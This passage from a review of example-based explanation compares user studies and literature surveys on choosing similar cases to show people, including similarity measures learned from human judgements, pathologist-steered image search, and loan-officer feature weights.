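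The table shows how often the recipients chose the right species with neutral decision support. The last column is for a joint measure trained on all the triplets. The column before it is for one trained after filtering, which is explained below.

| Weights (two informative features, two irrelevant) | Accuracy of the weights themselves | Classifier's measure | Recipient-only measure | Joint measure, filtered | Joint measure, unfiltered |
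|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 50% | 75.3% | 56.8% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 80% | 89.9% | 77.5% | 90.1% | 80.1% |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 83% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 92.8% | 84.8% |
| 1, 256, 256, 256 | 92% | 89.7% | 86.8% | 94.9% | 88.0% |
| 256, 1, 256, 256 | 92.5% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 95.5% | 88.0% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The recipient in the first row looks only at tail length and texture. A measure learned from this recipient alone did little better than guessing, probably because both species included close matches on those two features. The recipient then had no basis for choosing between the species, which is the danger of relying entirely on weights derived from the recipient.

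The joint measure avoided this failure but gave this recipient no real advantage over the classifier's own measure. The difference was 0.6 percentage points, and both figures have margins of error of more than five points. Adding the recipient's judgements helped more as their weights became more informative. The confidence intervals of the joint measure and the classifier's measure are separate only in the last two rows.

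Filtering removed every triplet in which the recipient had chosen a case from the wrong class over one from the right class. Without this filtering, the joint measure did worse than the classifier's measure for five of the six recipients. So the successful version used people's judgements only where they didn't conflict with the labels.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the filtered triplets helped simply because they contained extra information about the labels, using the recipient in the fourth row. Accuracy was 72.3 per cent with triplets made from the labels alone, and 96.0 per cent with triplets in which both candidates belonged to the same class, so that the choice revealed nothing about the label. The useful information was therefore about which cases resemble each other within a class. This gives some support to the compromise of using the recipient's weights to choose only among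 cases with the same prediction.

Persuasive examples from the joint measure led all six recipients to the right answer every time, including the one who looked only at irrelevant features. That recipient contributed nothing useful, so those correct answers came entirely from the choice of examples. The classifier made no mistakes on these insects, but if it had, the same method would presumably have led recipients to the wrong answer just as reliably. Liu and colleagues used persuasive examples to compare measures and advise against using them in practice.

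### Butterflies, moths and chest X-rays

The human experiments used 200 photographs of butterflies and moths, and 3,166 chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia. Eighty people recruited online gave 4,000 triplet judgements of the insects, and 100 gave 2,000 judgements of the X-rays. Filtering would remove 16 per cent of the insect judgements and 21 per cent of the X-ray judgements. Participants then classified new pictures with the help of one example from each class.

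| Examples shown | Accuracy, butterflies and moths | Accuracy, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest by the classifier's measure | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest by the joint measure | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive, classifier's measure | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive, joint measure | 97.8% | 90.0% |

These effects are large. On the insects, the examples chosen by the classifier's similarity measure were significantly worse than random ones, although the classifier was right 97.5 per cent of the time. An accurate model's similarity measure can evidently be useless to people.

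It is less clear why the joint measure helped. People saw the example that each measure had chosen from the predicted class and said which looked more like the query. They chose the joint measure's example 53 per cent of the time for insects (p = 0.04) and 52 per cent for X-rays, which was not significant. It is odd that accuracy rose by 35 and 15 percentage points if the new examples hardly looked more similar. The examples from the opposite class may explain part of the gain, but people did not compare those directly.

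On the X-rays, different versions of the joint measure predicted 56 to 60 per cent of people's held-out triplet judgements, and the classifier's measure predicted 57 to 59 per cent, according to a table in the paper's appendix. The appendix text gives higher figures for the joint measure, up to 72 per cent. If the table is right, the joint measure was barely closer to people's sense of similarity on X-rays, and something else about it must have improved their decisions. On the insects it was clearly closer, predicting 71 to 76 per cent of judgements against the classifier's 61 to 63.

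The participants were also laypeople. Those who judged X-rays had only short instructions on where to look, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such participants may judge similarity by whatever stands out. They expect the method to work for experts too, but haven't tested it. They also warn that similarity judgements may contain biases against some groups of patients, which the network would learn.

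The most important limitation for the loan officer's case is that the researchers pooled people's similarity judgements, so everyone saw examples chosen by the same measure, whether or not it matched their own view. The study therefore supports taking people's sense of similarity into account, but it doesn't test whether each recipient should have their own weights.

The study also did not test whether examples help people understand a model, because participants never saw a prediction. With neutral support they classified 79 per cent of X-rays correctly, while the classifier alone got 97 per cent right. A group that saw both the examples and the prediction might have done better than either of the groups that saw only examples, or might have followed the classifier's mistakes.

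### Pathologists who steer the search

Another approach lets recipients adjust the search themselves. For *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) built SMILY, a prototype that finds images of tissue from past patients and shows their diagnoses. In early interviews, pathologists said they wanted to control which kinds of similarity counted. A pathologist might care about inflammation at one moment and want to ignore it the next, so a fixed set of weights for each person would not have been enough.

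SMILY uses a neural network to turn each image into 128 numbers and returns the past images with the nearest numbers. Pathologists can refine the results in three ways:

- **By region.** The pathologist crops the image to, say, one gland, and the crop becomes the new query. This is close to giving everything outside the crop a weight of zero.
- **By example.** The pathologist picks results that show the right feature. The system averages their representations and searches from that average, ignoring the original query.
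- **By concept.** The pathologist moves a slider to ask for more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands.

To create the sliders, two pathologists labelled 100 images for each concept's presence. A linear classifier then found the boundary in the space of representations that best separated images with the concept from images without it. The direction at right angles to this boundary, $V_c$, points towards more of the concept. If *q* is the query's representation and *s* the slider setting, the system searches from

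$$q'=q+s\,V_c$$

About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set.

Moving a slider shifts the query itself, so it can change which past image is nearest even when reweighting the features cannot. Suppose each image is described by only two numbers, the first showing how fused its glands are. The query is (0.2, 0.5), and two past images are at (0.3, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5). The first past image is nearer at any positive weight the pathologist gives to fused glands, since the images differ on nothing else. Moving the slider by 0.5 shifts the query to (0.7, 0.5), and the second past image becomes the nearest. The pathologist now sees cases similar to a hypothetical patient with more fused glands. This is useful for testing a diagnosis, but the system should not present such a case as the closest precedent for the real patient.

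Cai and colleagues first checked whether the tools changed the results as intended. Pathologists rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the wanted feature appeared in the results, without knowing which results had been refined.

| Tool | Query images | Without refinement | With refinement | Refined results showed more of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 10 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% of cases |
| Example | 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% of cases |
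| Concept | 40 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% of cases |

Refining by example was weakest, partly because a chosen image also contains features the pathologist did not mean to select. The sliders had a similar but smaller problem. The slider for fused glands, at its highest setting, sometimes returned harmless connective tissue with small dots that looked like very fused glands.

Twelve pathologists then used SMILY for three difficult prostate images and a conventional grid of similar images for three others. They rated both on seven-point scales.

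| Rating | Conventional | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust: the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust: the system's benevolence | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Would use it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All these differences were significant, and all twelve participants preferred SMILY. But neither diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) nor confidence differed significantly, which shows that people can come to trust a search much more without making measurably better decisions. With only 36 diagnoses for each interface, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

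The higher ratings may not be due only to control over similarity. SMILY also let pathologists group results by diagnosis, see several variants of each, and view a chart of how far each result was from the query, while the conventional interface was a plain ranked grid. Pathologists could well have valued the grouping itself, since they had said in interviews that they wanted to compare the alternatives.

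The pathologists' comments show a benefit and a risk of steering the search. When a result looked odd, some cropped out the part they suspected of causing it and searched again, to check whether they or the system had made a mistake. Others became more confident in a diagnosis as each refinement returned more images with that diagnosis. Such images are weak evidence when the pathologist has just asked for images with the features of that diagnosis. One pathologist worried about steering the results towards a personal interpretation, and Cai and colleagues list confirmation bias as a risk.

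### Choosing which parts of a picture count

An experiment with bird photographs better isolates the effect of control. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...*, used a classifier that compares patches of a photograph with patches of similar training images. One group saw the prediction with five matching training images. The other group could also select which of the photograph's 49 patches the system should use, then see an updated prediction and new examples. Selecting patches amounts to giving each one a weight of 1 or 0.

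Eighteen participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the original prediction was right.

| | Fixed examples | User selects the patches |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Original prediction right | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Original prediction wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |

The overall difference was not significant. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the birds were usually so clearly visible that the system was already using the right parts of the image, and that a better selection often didn't help because of the classifier's limits. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the choice of examples alone, although a new selection could also change the prediction.

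Participants seem to have treated a stable prediction as a reliable one. When a wrong prediction stayed the same after they changed the patches, they rejected it only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 62 to 65 per cent when the prediction changed. A loan officer who changes the weights and still sees the same precedent could likewise be reassured, even if the precedent is poor.

### Changing the prototypes

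*iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) is an interactive version of the Bayesian Case Model of Kim, Rudin and Shah, which learns a prototype and a set of important features for each cluster. Users can mark a feature as important or unimportant, or make a different case the prototype.

The system also asks how confident the user is. If the user is very confident that a feature matters, the system marks it as important and sorts the cases again. If the user is only somewhat confident, the system raises the feature's prior probability of being important, then uses the data to decide whether to mark it. When the data contradict the user's choice, the system tells the user and invites them to repeat the choice with high confidence if they feel strongly about it. This could be a good way to handle disagreement with a loan officer, because the officer would learn about the conflict before overriding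 the data.

Twenty-four people said how they wanted to group a set of coloured and patterned shapes, saw the original model's grouping, and then adjusted it. They rated how well each grouping matched what they wanted. The researchers had designed the shapes so that several groupings fitted the data equally well. Following the user therefore never made the fit worse, so the experiment did not test what happens when a user's preference conflicts with the data.

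The match improved significantly in all eight conditions. (The reported test statistics are about 6.1, but the statistic for the test named in the paper cannot exceed 4.9 with 24 pairs of ratings, so the researchers may have used a different test.) The improvement shows that people could get the grouping they had asked for, but not that the grouping helped them understand anything or make better decisions.

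In a small pilot study, three programming teachers used the system to group students' solutions before grading them. They said it let them give feedback on more submissions than the two interfaces without it did. But a single odd solution in a group confused them, and they wanted to choose higher-level features, such as the structure of a program, instead of keywords.

### Learning weights from feedback

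Recipients who can't state their weights may still be able to compare cases. In the running example, if the officer says that applicant B is more like the query than applicant A, income can weigh at most 1.29 times as much as years in the job. Suppose the officer then compares two cases with a different query. The first differs from it by 0.2 in income and 0.5 in years, and the second by 0.6 in income and 0.2 in years. If the officer says the first is closer, income must weigh at least 0.66 times as much as years. These two answers narrow the ratio to between 0.66 and 1.29, though real answers will sometimes contradict each other.

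Stahl's *Approximation of Utility Functions by Learning Similarity Measures* describes a case-based reasoning method that learns a similarity measure from a user's comparisons of cases. The user sees a ranked list of cases and corrects the order of some of them. The program then counts the pairs of cases that a similarity measure ranks in the opposite order to the user, and searches for a measure with fewer such errors.

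The method learns both how much each feature weighs and how differences in that feature affect similarity. With a weight alone, a difference counts the same in either direction. But someone who asks for a car at 10,000 euros will usually be just as happy with one at 9,000, and not with one at 11,000. In Doyle and colleagues' method, experts drew curves by hand for a similar purpose.

Stahl tested the method on used cars with eight features and simulated customers, who chose the best three of ten cars according to a hidden similarity measure, with occasional mistakes. The learned measure was clearly better than the initial one only after more than about 100 of these choices. With fewer, it was worse because it fitted the details of those few choices too closely. Learning only the eight weights would probably take less feedback, but an officer may not want to rank dozens of lists before getting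 any benefit.

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* applies a more general distance to the same problem. The paper (2026) estimates it from triplet judgements:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{(a-b)^{\top}K\,(a-b)}$$

The numbers on the diagonal of the matrix *K* are ordinary feature weights. The others describe how differences in two features combine, so a higher income could, for example, partly make up for less time in a job. The method allows for inconsistent answers by assuming that people are more likely to choose correctly when one case is much closer than the other. In experiments, the estimates approached the true matrix. The method is intended for training models that treat similar people similarly, so it matters whose judgements define *K*, since an applicant and a loan officer might give quite different answers.

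Witschel and Martin (2019), in *Learning and Engineering Similarity Functions for Business Recommenders*, propose a lighter form of feedback, arguing that people are bad at estimating weights but can recognise a case that doesn't belong. Their earlier system estimated the effort a new project would take from similar past projects, and let users remove projects they considered dissimilar. The estimate changed immediately, which gave users a reason to give feedback. The system could then adjust its weights so that rejected cases ranked lower in future.

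This feedback can also reveal missing features. Suppose three past projects have nearly identical recorded features, but the user reads the full descriptions and rejects one. No set of weights can explain that choice, so an engineer should look for a difference that the data do not record. This partly answers Dodge's objection that recorded features are incomplete. For example, a car insurer might notice that its staff keep rejecting precedents because of the driver's drinking habits.

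The paper proposes a method and reports no new experiment, although Witschel and Martin say that users of the earlier system felt confident about removing cases and trusted its results more. One weakness is that a manager who hopes for a low estimate can remove the expensive projects. If the system learns from those choices, it will favour cheap projects for everyone else too. Asking managers which projects to remove before showing them the costs would reduce this problem.

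*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) presents a method that aims to avoid asking people for feedback by learning from the options they explore while customising a robot's signals. For visual and audio signals, the ones people later ranked highest were closer to an example from the customisation session in this method's representation than in others, which the paper takes as a sign that they are easier to explain by example. But nobody judged those explanations, and the comparison seems to use each representation's own similarity scores, so a representation that placed all signals close together would also do well.

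### How much people differ

Personal weights are worth using only if people differ enough and in a way that weights can describe. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, studied this with ten public datasets covering about 20,000 people. Some had judged how similar faces were, and others had rated the appeal of faces, artworks, photographs, jokes or smells.

The method compares increasingly flexible models of how people differ. In the simplest, everyone makes the same judgements. In the next, people can put different weights on shared dimensions. The third also allows people to value opposite ends of a dimension, and the last adds personal reactions to particular items. A neural network estimates a new person's settings from a few judgements and predicts their other judgements.

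In one set of face comparisons, 20 triplet judgements per person raised the accuracy of these predictions from 58.8 to 65.0 per cent. On faces new to both the person and the model, accuracy rose from 57.4 to 62.9 per cent. More flexible models hardly improved on personal weights for most of the face data. A short questionnaire might therefore be enough to estimate a recipient's weights. However, the gain was small, and in another set of face comparisons it was one percentage point or less.

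Twenty judgements were enough partly because the network had already learned from many other people how judgements tend to vary. Stahl's method started without that knowledge, and a bank with a dozen loan officers would be in much the same position.

For artworks, personal weights were not enough. About 28 per cent of people had the opposite preference to the majority between abstract and figurative art. But this result concerns how much people like the pictures, and two people with opposite tastes may still agree on which pictures are similar. A distance formula also squares the difference, so the distance does not depend on which end of the scale a person prefers.

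Some methods estimate many more weights for each person. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) starts with DreamSim, which models how people in general judge image similarity. It learns 1,792 personal weights from each participant's judgements of 100 images, then uses them to predict that person's judgements for about 9,000 images. A hundred images form only 4,950 pairs, or fewer than three per weight, so the weights may partly reflect chance. The weights also apply to unnamed numbers inside a network, so a recipient could not check or correct them.

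In *AlignFace* (2026), people judged which of two faces looked more like a third, both overall and on each of several attributes. The model first learns the attribute differences and then combines them into an overall distance, which makes the reasons for a similarity judgment easier to see. A similar approach to loans could show that two applicants match on job history but not on income, while still learning from people how much each attribute counts.

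In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) had 115 people decide which of two pairs of words or pictures was more similar, and compared their answers with those of 12 widely used models. The models' answers only partially matched people's. Some of this gap is unavoidable because people disagree with each other, and no single measure can match them all. If seven out of ten people choose one pair and three choose the other, a single measure can match at most seven of them.

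One person's weights may also change from query to query. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The dog seems the odd one out if the cart counts as a vehicle. But when a picture of a deer is the context, people pick the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals. Born and colleagues' model uses the context picture to change how much each direction in the representation counts, and it predicted people's choices up to 15 per cent better than a model without context.

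The size of that improvement should be interpreted with caution. Participants picked the two pictures out of eight that were most similar to the context picture, and the researchers later turned these choices into odd-one-out questions. A model that is not given the context picture therefore lacks part of the question participants answered. Still, the example shows why a single set of weights per recipient may be too crude. The bank might have to collect an officer's judgements about employees and pensioners separately.

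## What the surveys of example-based explanation found

Surveys of example-based explanation mostly cover how programs find examples, and they have few user studies to draw on. Studies that use people's own sense of similarity to guide this search are scattered across medicine, psychology, robotics and business software, and nobody seems to have surveyed them together.

The oldest survey, by Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt (2005), sorts explanations in case-based reasoning by the goals they serve. Keane and Kenny surveyed twin systems in 2019, and Poché and colleagues surveyed methods that show real training examples in 2023. *Explainable Case-Based Reasoning* (Schoenborn, Weber and colleagues, 2021) and *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2025) cover explanation in case-based reasoning more widely. *Towards Human-centered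 Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) reviews studies with human participants for all kinds of explanation. The newest survey is the chapter by Nematov and colleagues, which the University of Haifa's publication record dates to 1 January 2026.

| Survey | Literature covered | Main divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Keane and Kenny | 1,102 search results checked, 379 kept, 90 read in full, 34 on twin systems | Research group and period; global or local weights |
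| Schoenborn and colleagues | 261 documents reviewed, 52 relevant | Definition, model-agnostic methods, model-based methods, visualisation |
| Poché and colleagues | No search described | Similar examples, contrastive examples, influential examples, prototypes, concepts |
| Ma | Studies of what people need from explanations and how they respond, up to May 2022 | Explanations of the whole model or of one prediction |
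| Pradeep and colleagues | 300 records found, 101 articles analysed | Type of explanation, how the system generates it, how it presents it, use of other explanation techniques |
| Nematov and colleagues | Representative methods | Model-based, feature-based and example-based methods |

### How thorough the searches were

Keane and Kenny describe their search in the most detail. Between January and March 2019 they ran four keyword searches on Google Scholar, then went through the papers that cited eight key articles. The 34 papers on twin systems described only 21 different systems. The search was probably fairly complete, because the same papers kept turning up. The citation search covered 352 results but added only 20 papers for closer reading.

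They found fewer than five papers that adequately tested with users whether cases make a model easier to interpret, but they don't say what makes a test adequate. They judged most of the 1,102 results by title and abstract, so the count shouldn't be read as a share of all 1,102. Four papers would be about 4 per cent of the 90 they read in full, or 12 per cent of the 34 on twin systems.

Schoenborn and colleagues give a different impression, describing their 52 relevant documents as "mostly including user studies", though they also conclude that the field still needs large studies with users. Both surveys could be right, since they cover different papers and only one requires the tests to be adequate.

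Their search has a bias that they partly acknowledge. After searching by keyword, they looked through the publication lists of authors who had already contributed to the subject, which tends to find more work by the same community. Most of the relevant papers came from one conference on case-based reasoning and its workshops. Pradeep and colleagues searched five databases and also found much of their material at that conference. Both searches could easily have missed a study of how pathologists search for similar images if it didn't use the term "case-based reasoning".

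Poché and colleagues don't describe a literature search, so readers can't tell whether they looked for a method that is missing from their survey. Ma wrote his survey in May 2022, earlier than its date suggests, and warns that its literature is not up to date. It predates the experiments by Chen, Liao and colleagues, by Liu, Tian and colleagues, and by Casolin, Salim and Newell.

### Categories that conflict

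The surveys use some terms differently. Schoenborn and colleagues reserve "explainable case-based reasoning" for case-based systems that explain their own output, and they give Nugent and Cunningham's method as an example that doesn't qualify. But their taxonomy includes a twin system, even though its cases explain a neural network. Pradeep and colleagues use the term both for systems that explain their own output and for those that use cases to explain another model. The rise from 52 relevant documents in 2021 to 101 in 2025 is therefore a poor measure of how much the field has grown.

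Pradeep and colleagues divide these systems into pure, twin and hybrid. A pure system makes its predictions from cases, a twin system uses cases to explain a separate model, and a hybrid system adds a general explanation technique such as SHAP. They say twin systems usually don't use such techniques. However, COLE, the best-performing twin method in Kenny and Keane's tests, searches among scores from feature-attribution methods, so it has traits of both a twin and a hybrid.

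The terms "local" and "global" are also confusing because papers define them differently. Keane and Kenny, like Poché and colleagues, call weights global if they are the same for every query and local if they change from query to query. Pradeep and colleagues call a similarity measure local if it compares cases on a single attribute, global if it uses all attributes, and quasi-local if it uses a selected few. A loan officer who compares every applicant by job history alone is therefore using global weights in the first sense and a local measure in the second.

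The surveys also differ in how they classify Caruana and colleagues' 1999 method, which measures distance in a network's last hidden layer. Keane and Kenny call this local weighting, while Poché and colleagues list it as having no weighting. Both descriptions make sense, because the formula counts every number in that layer equally, but how much an input affects those numbers can vary from case to case.

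The term "example-based" has no fixed meaning. Nematov and colleagues mainly mean influential examples by it, so their recommendation of example-based methods provides little evidence about whether seeing a similar past applicant will help a loan officer.

### What the surveys conclude about similarity

None of the surveys names a best similarity measure. Keane and Kenny report that local weights did clearly better than global ones in the early Korean work. In later tests, however, weights from LIME, which are also local, were not appreciably better than global ones. They call for controlled comparisons to find out which weights suit which subjects and tasks. Four years later, Poché and colleagues still found it unclear whether any approach was better than the others.

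Poché and colleagues' one firm conclusion is that examples can explain a model only if the similarity measure takes the model into account. A program can do this by comparing cases in a space relevant to the model or by weighting the cases. The requirement follows from their aim of explaining the model, so it doesn't rule out other measures when the recipient only wants evidence about the applicant.

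Poché and colleagues warn that people may notice a shared colour when the model used the shape, citing Nauta and colleagues' work on prototypes. The warning is plausible, but that work tested a network and doesn't show how often people make the mistake. Poché and colleagues also say that people who don't know the dataset well won't be able to draw conclusions from examples. If so, a loan officer who has seen thousands of applications may learn something from a past case that is of little use to the applicant.

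According to Ma, the systems in user studies usually look for similar examples only among training cases with the same label as the query, comparing either the features or a model's internal representation. This search leaves out similar cases with the opposite label, which might have made participants doubt the prediction, so it limits what the studies can show. Chen and colleagues' participants benefited from seeing that the model had been wrong about similar people.

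Pradeep and colleagues sort similarity measures into four families. Direct measures compare features one by one, as Euclidean distance does. Transformation measures count the changes needed to turn one case into the other, such as letter substitutions between two words. Information-theoretic measures work on raw data without turning it into features, and the fourth family uses machine learning. Pradeep and colleagues also suggest that measures using all attributes are more accurate but less transparent than those using one. The loss of transparency is plausible, but using more attributes does not always improve accuracy. On Mollah's leukaemia data, for example, a nearest-neighbour classifier did much better when features that separated the classes poorly were given less weight.

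Schoenborn and colleagues accept that a case-based system can resemble a black box if users cannot see how it judged similarity. They describe a breast-cancer system by Lamy and colleagues that is designed to prevent this. It shows past cases as columns, ordered by similarity to the query. Each attribute value is a box that stretches across the cases sharing it, and a taller box means the attribute has more weight. Colours stand for the possible classes, so the user can judge the query by the dominant colour.

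In one example, the box for "bare nuclei" is taller than the box for uniform cell shape. A doctor who thinks cell shape matters more can see the disagreement immediately, although the weights are still the system's.

### What people want from an explanation

The 2005 overview by Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt is about what the recipient is trying to achieve. Schoenborn and colleagues take four goals from it. An explanation can provide transparency by showing how the system reached its answer, or justification by showing why the answer is a good one. It can also show which information was relevant, or teach the user about the subject. Schoenborn and colleagues add a fifth goal from later work, giving context about the current situation.

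Sørmo and Cassens, who also co-wrote the 2005 paper, had already used such goals in *Explanation Goals in Case-Based Reasoning* (2004) to criticise treating a retrieved case as the whole explanation. In terms of the goals above, a similar applicant who defaulted may help justify refusing a loan without providing any transparency.

*Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt, 2008) applied the idea of different goals to a working system. CREEK stores general knowledge about its subject as well as past cases. According to Schoenborn and colleagues, it can explain in words which attributes matched and what those attributes imply about others, which gives the user more information than the case alone.

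However, recipients with the same goal may need different feature weights. Two loan officers may both want a justification, but one may judge applicants mainly by income and the other by job history.

### Do people prefer examples?

The surveys disagree about whether people accept similar cases as explanations, and some of them contradict themselves. Schoenborn and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey in which people preferred case-based explanations of blood alcohol predictions to rule-based explanations or none. They also cite a study by Binns and colleagues to support the claim that a decision reached from data points can feel impersonal, so people may not accept a similar case as an explanation. In their own discussion, they add that someone may reject a decision based on another person's experience, even if the two people are very similar. Better similarity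 weights wouldn't satisfy someone who objects in principle to being judged by another person's record.

Poché and colleagues say in their introduction that user studies have shown examples to be better than several other kinds of explanation, and they later call similar examples generally more convincing. In their conclusion, however, they say that user studies are lacking. These statements can all be true if the existing studies are favourable but few, but then the claim in the introduction sounds too strong.

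Pradeep and colleagues call case-based reasoning one of the most effective strategies in explainable AI. They cite an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, but it is poor support for this claim because the examples did not improve people's performance.

More recent papers also tend to favour examples. Zhang and colleagues, summarising earlier work, say that people found examples intuitive and so preferred them, especially people with less technical skill or knowledge of the subject. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which argues for using prototypes with tabular data, says that prototypes are the easiest explanations for people without a background in machine learning. It compares them to doctors' "illness scripts", which are mental pictures of how a disease typically looks.

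The same paper holds that people's trust in a system depends on how well its explanations fit the ideas they already have. If so, examples chosen to suit the recipient will increase trust whether or not the model is trustworthy. The paper also warns that people who don't see a prototype have to imagine one, and may rely on biased assumptions to do so.

Part of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish whether people find an example convincing, say they prefer it, or make better decisions with it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, most people who preferred feature scores had done better with examples. In a survey that reported only preferences, their answers would have counted as evidence against examples.

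### Recipient-derived weights have no category of their own

None of the classifications in the table has a category for weights derived from the recipient. The definitions in two of the surveys help explain why. A search based purely on the officer's weights would not qualify as a twin system under Keane and Kenny's definition. Poché and colleagues require the similarity measure to reflect the model. They list seven methods for finding similar examples and classify one as unweighted, one as globally weighted and five as locally weighted. This classification does not cover whose view of relevance the weights express.

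Poché and colleagues say a good counterfactual method should let the user choose which features may change. An applicant could, for example, rule out any counterfactual that involved being younger. This choice limits which changes the system may suggest, but it doesn't determine how much each feature counts towards similarity.

The surveys express caution about relying on people's views when a method explains a model through concepts, such as "wheel" or "striped". They highlight methods that find the concepts automatically, because asking experts which concepts are relevant invites confirmation bias. The same objection applies to asking a loan officer which features are relevant.

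The closest category in Schoenborn and colleagues' taxonomy is "user preferences", which they list under recommendation. Their starting point is that individuals weigh the characteristics of a situation differently, but they don't classify similarity measures on that basis. One system they describe explains film recommendations by showing similar films, based on attributes the user likes. This comes close to using recipient-derived weights, but they file it under nearest-neighbour examples. Liking an attribute is also different from finding it relevant, since an officer may consider a past bankruptcy highly relevant without liking it.

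Pradeep and colleagues mention the idea in passing. They imagine a system that predicts harmful drug reactions and compares patients on a few selected features, which could be either those that SHAP identifies as influential or "user-specified attributes". They treat these as alternative ways to tailor the same measure, although the first comes from the model and the second from the recipient. In their sample explanation, they write that the system chose the features "based on stakeholder intent and model attribution". A doctor reading this couldn't tell whether kidney function was on the list because the model relied on it or because a colleague had asked for it.

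Elsewhere they suggest that a system could adjust feature weights when users prefer certain kinds of cases, which they say can make retrieval more accurate. The only source they give for adapting similarity to feedback is a paper about complaints from fertility patients. Feedback may well produce cases that users like better, but those cases aren't necessarily better evidence. They also complain that current systems tend to show generic examples and rarely identify the cases most relevant to a particular person.

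Nematov and colleagues call for explanations that take account of the user's intent and align more closely with the model's behaviour. In AIDE, their earlier method, intent depends only on whether the prediction is correct, wrong or ambiguous, not on which features the user finds relevant.

Other recent reviews pay more attention to recipients but cover explanations in general. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) sets out to review user studies, which it says still lacked a comprehensive synthesis. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) reviews how systems present explanations and says developers often treat presentation as a secondary concern. Elhadri and colleagues' 2025 survey of part-prototype models is narrower.

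### What a survey can show when there are few studies

A survey can reliably describe what researchers have done even if their results are weak. Keane and Kenny found that hardly anyone had properly tested twin systems on users. This is good evidence of a gap because it depends on reading the papers, not on what the few tests found. Surveys can also show that researchers use the same word for different things or have forgotten earlier work. For example, Keane and Kenny point out that the LIME paper doesn't cite Nugent and Cunningham's similar method.

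A survey can't make up for missing experiments. Suppose that similar examples help people, and that four studies each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. The chance that at least three detect it is only 31 per cent, and the chance that none does is 6 per cent. A reviewer who simply counted positive and negative results could easily conclude that examples don't help. If researchers tend to publish only their successes, the count could instead make examples look more helpful than they are.

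Several surveys can also rely on the same few studies. Schoenborn and colleagues cite a 2003 study on people's preferences, and Keane and Kenny cite the same study for the value of retrieved cases to users. A reader of both surveys might think that two groups of participants had supported explanation by cases, when only one had.

Combining results is difficult too, because the studies measure different things. Ma notes that even researchers with similar design goals use different evaluation methods. An average of fairness ratings, confidence and correct decisions would mean very little. Pooling only the studies that measure correct decisions would make more sense, but these still differ in the task, the similarity measure and what participants saw beside each example. With so few studies, it would be hard to tell which differences mattered.

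The lack of a category for recipient-derived weights reflects how researchers sort their methods. It isn't evidence that such weights fail, or good evidence that nobody has tried using people's judgements of similarity. Cai and colleagues let pathologists steer a search for similar images in 2019, and Liu and colleagues trained a network on people's similarity judgements in 2023, but neither study is in the reference list of Pradeep and colleagues' 2025 survey.
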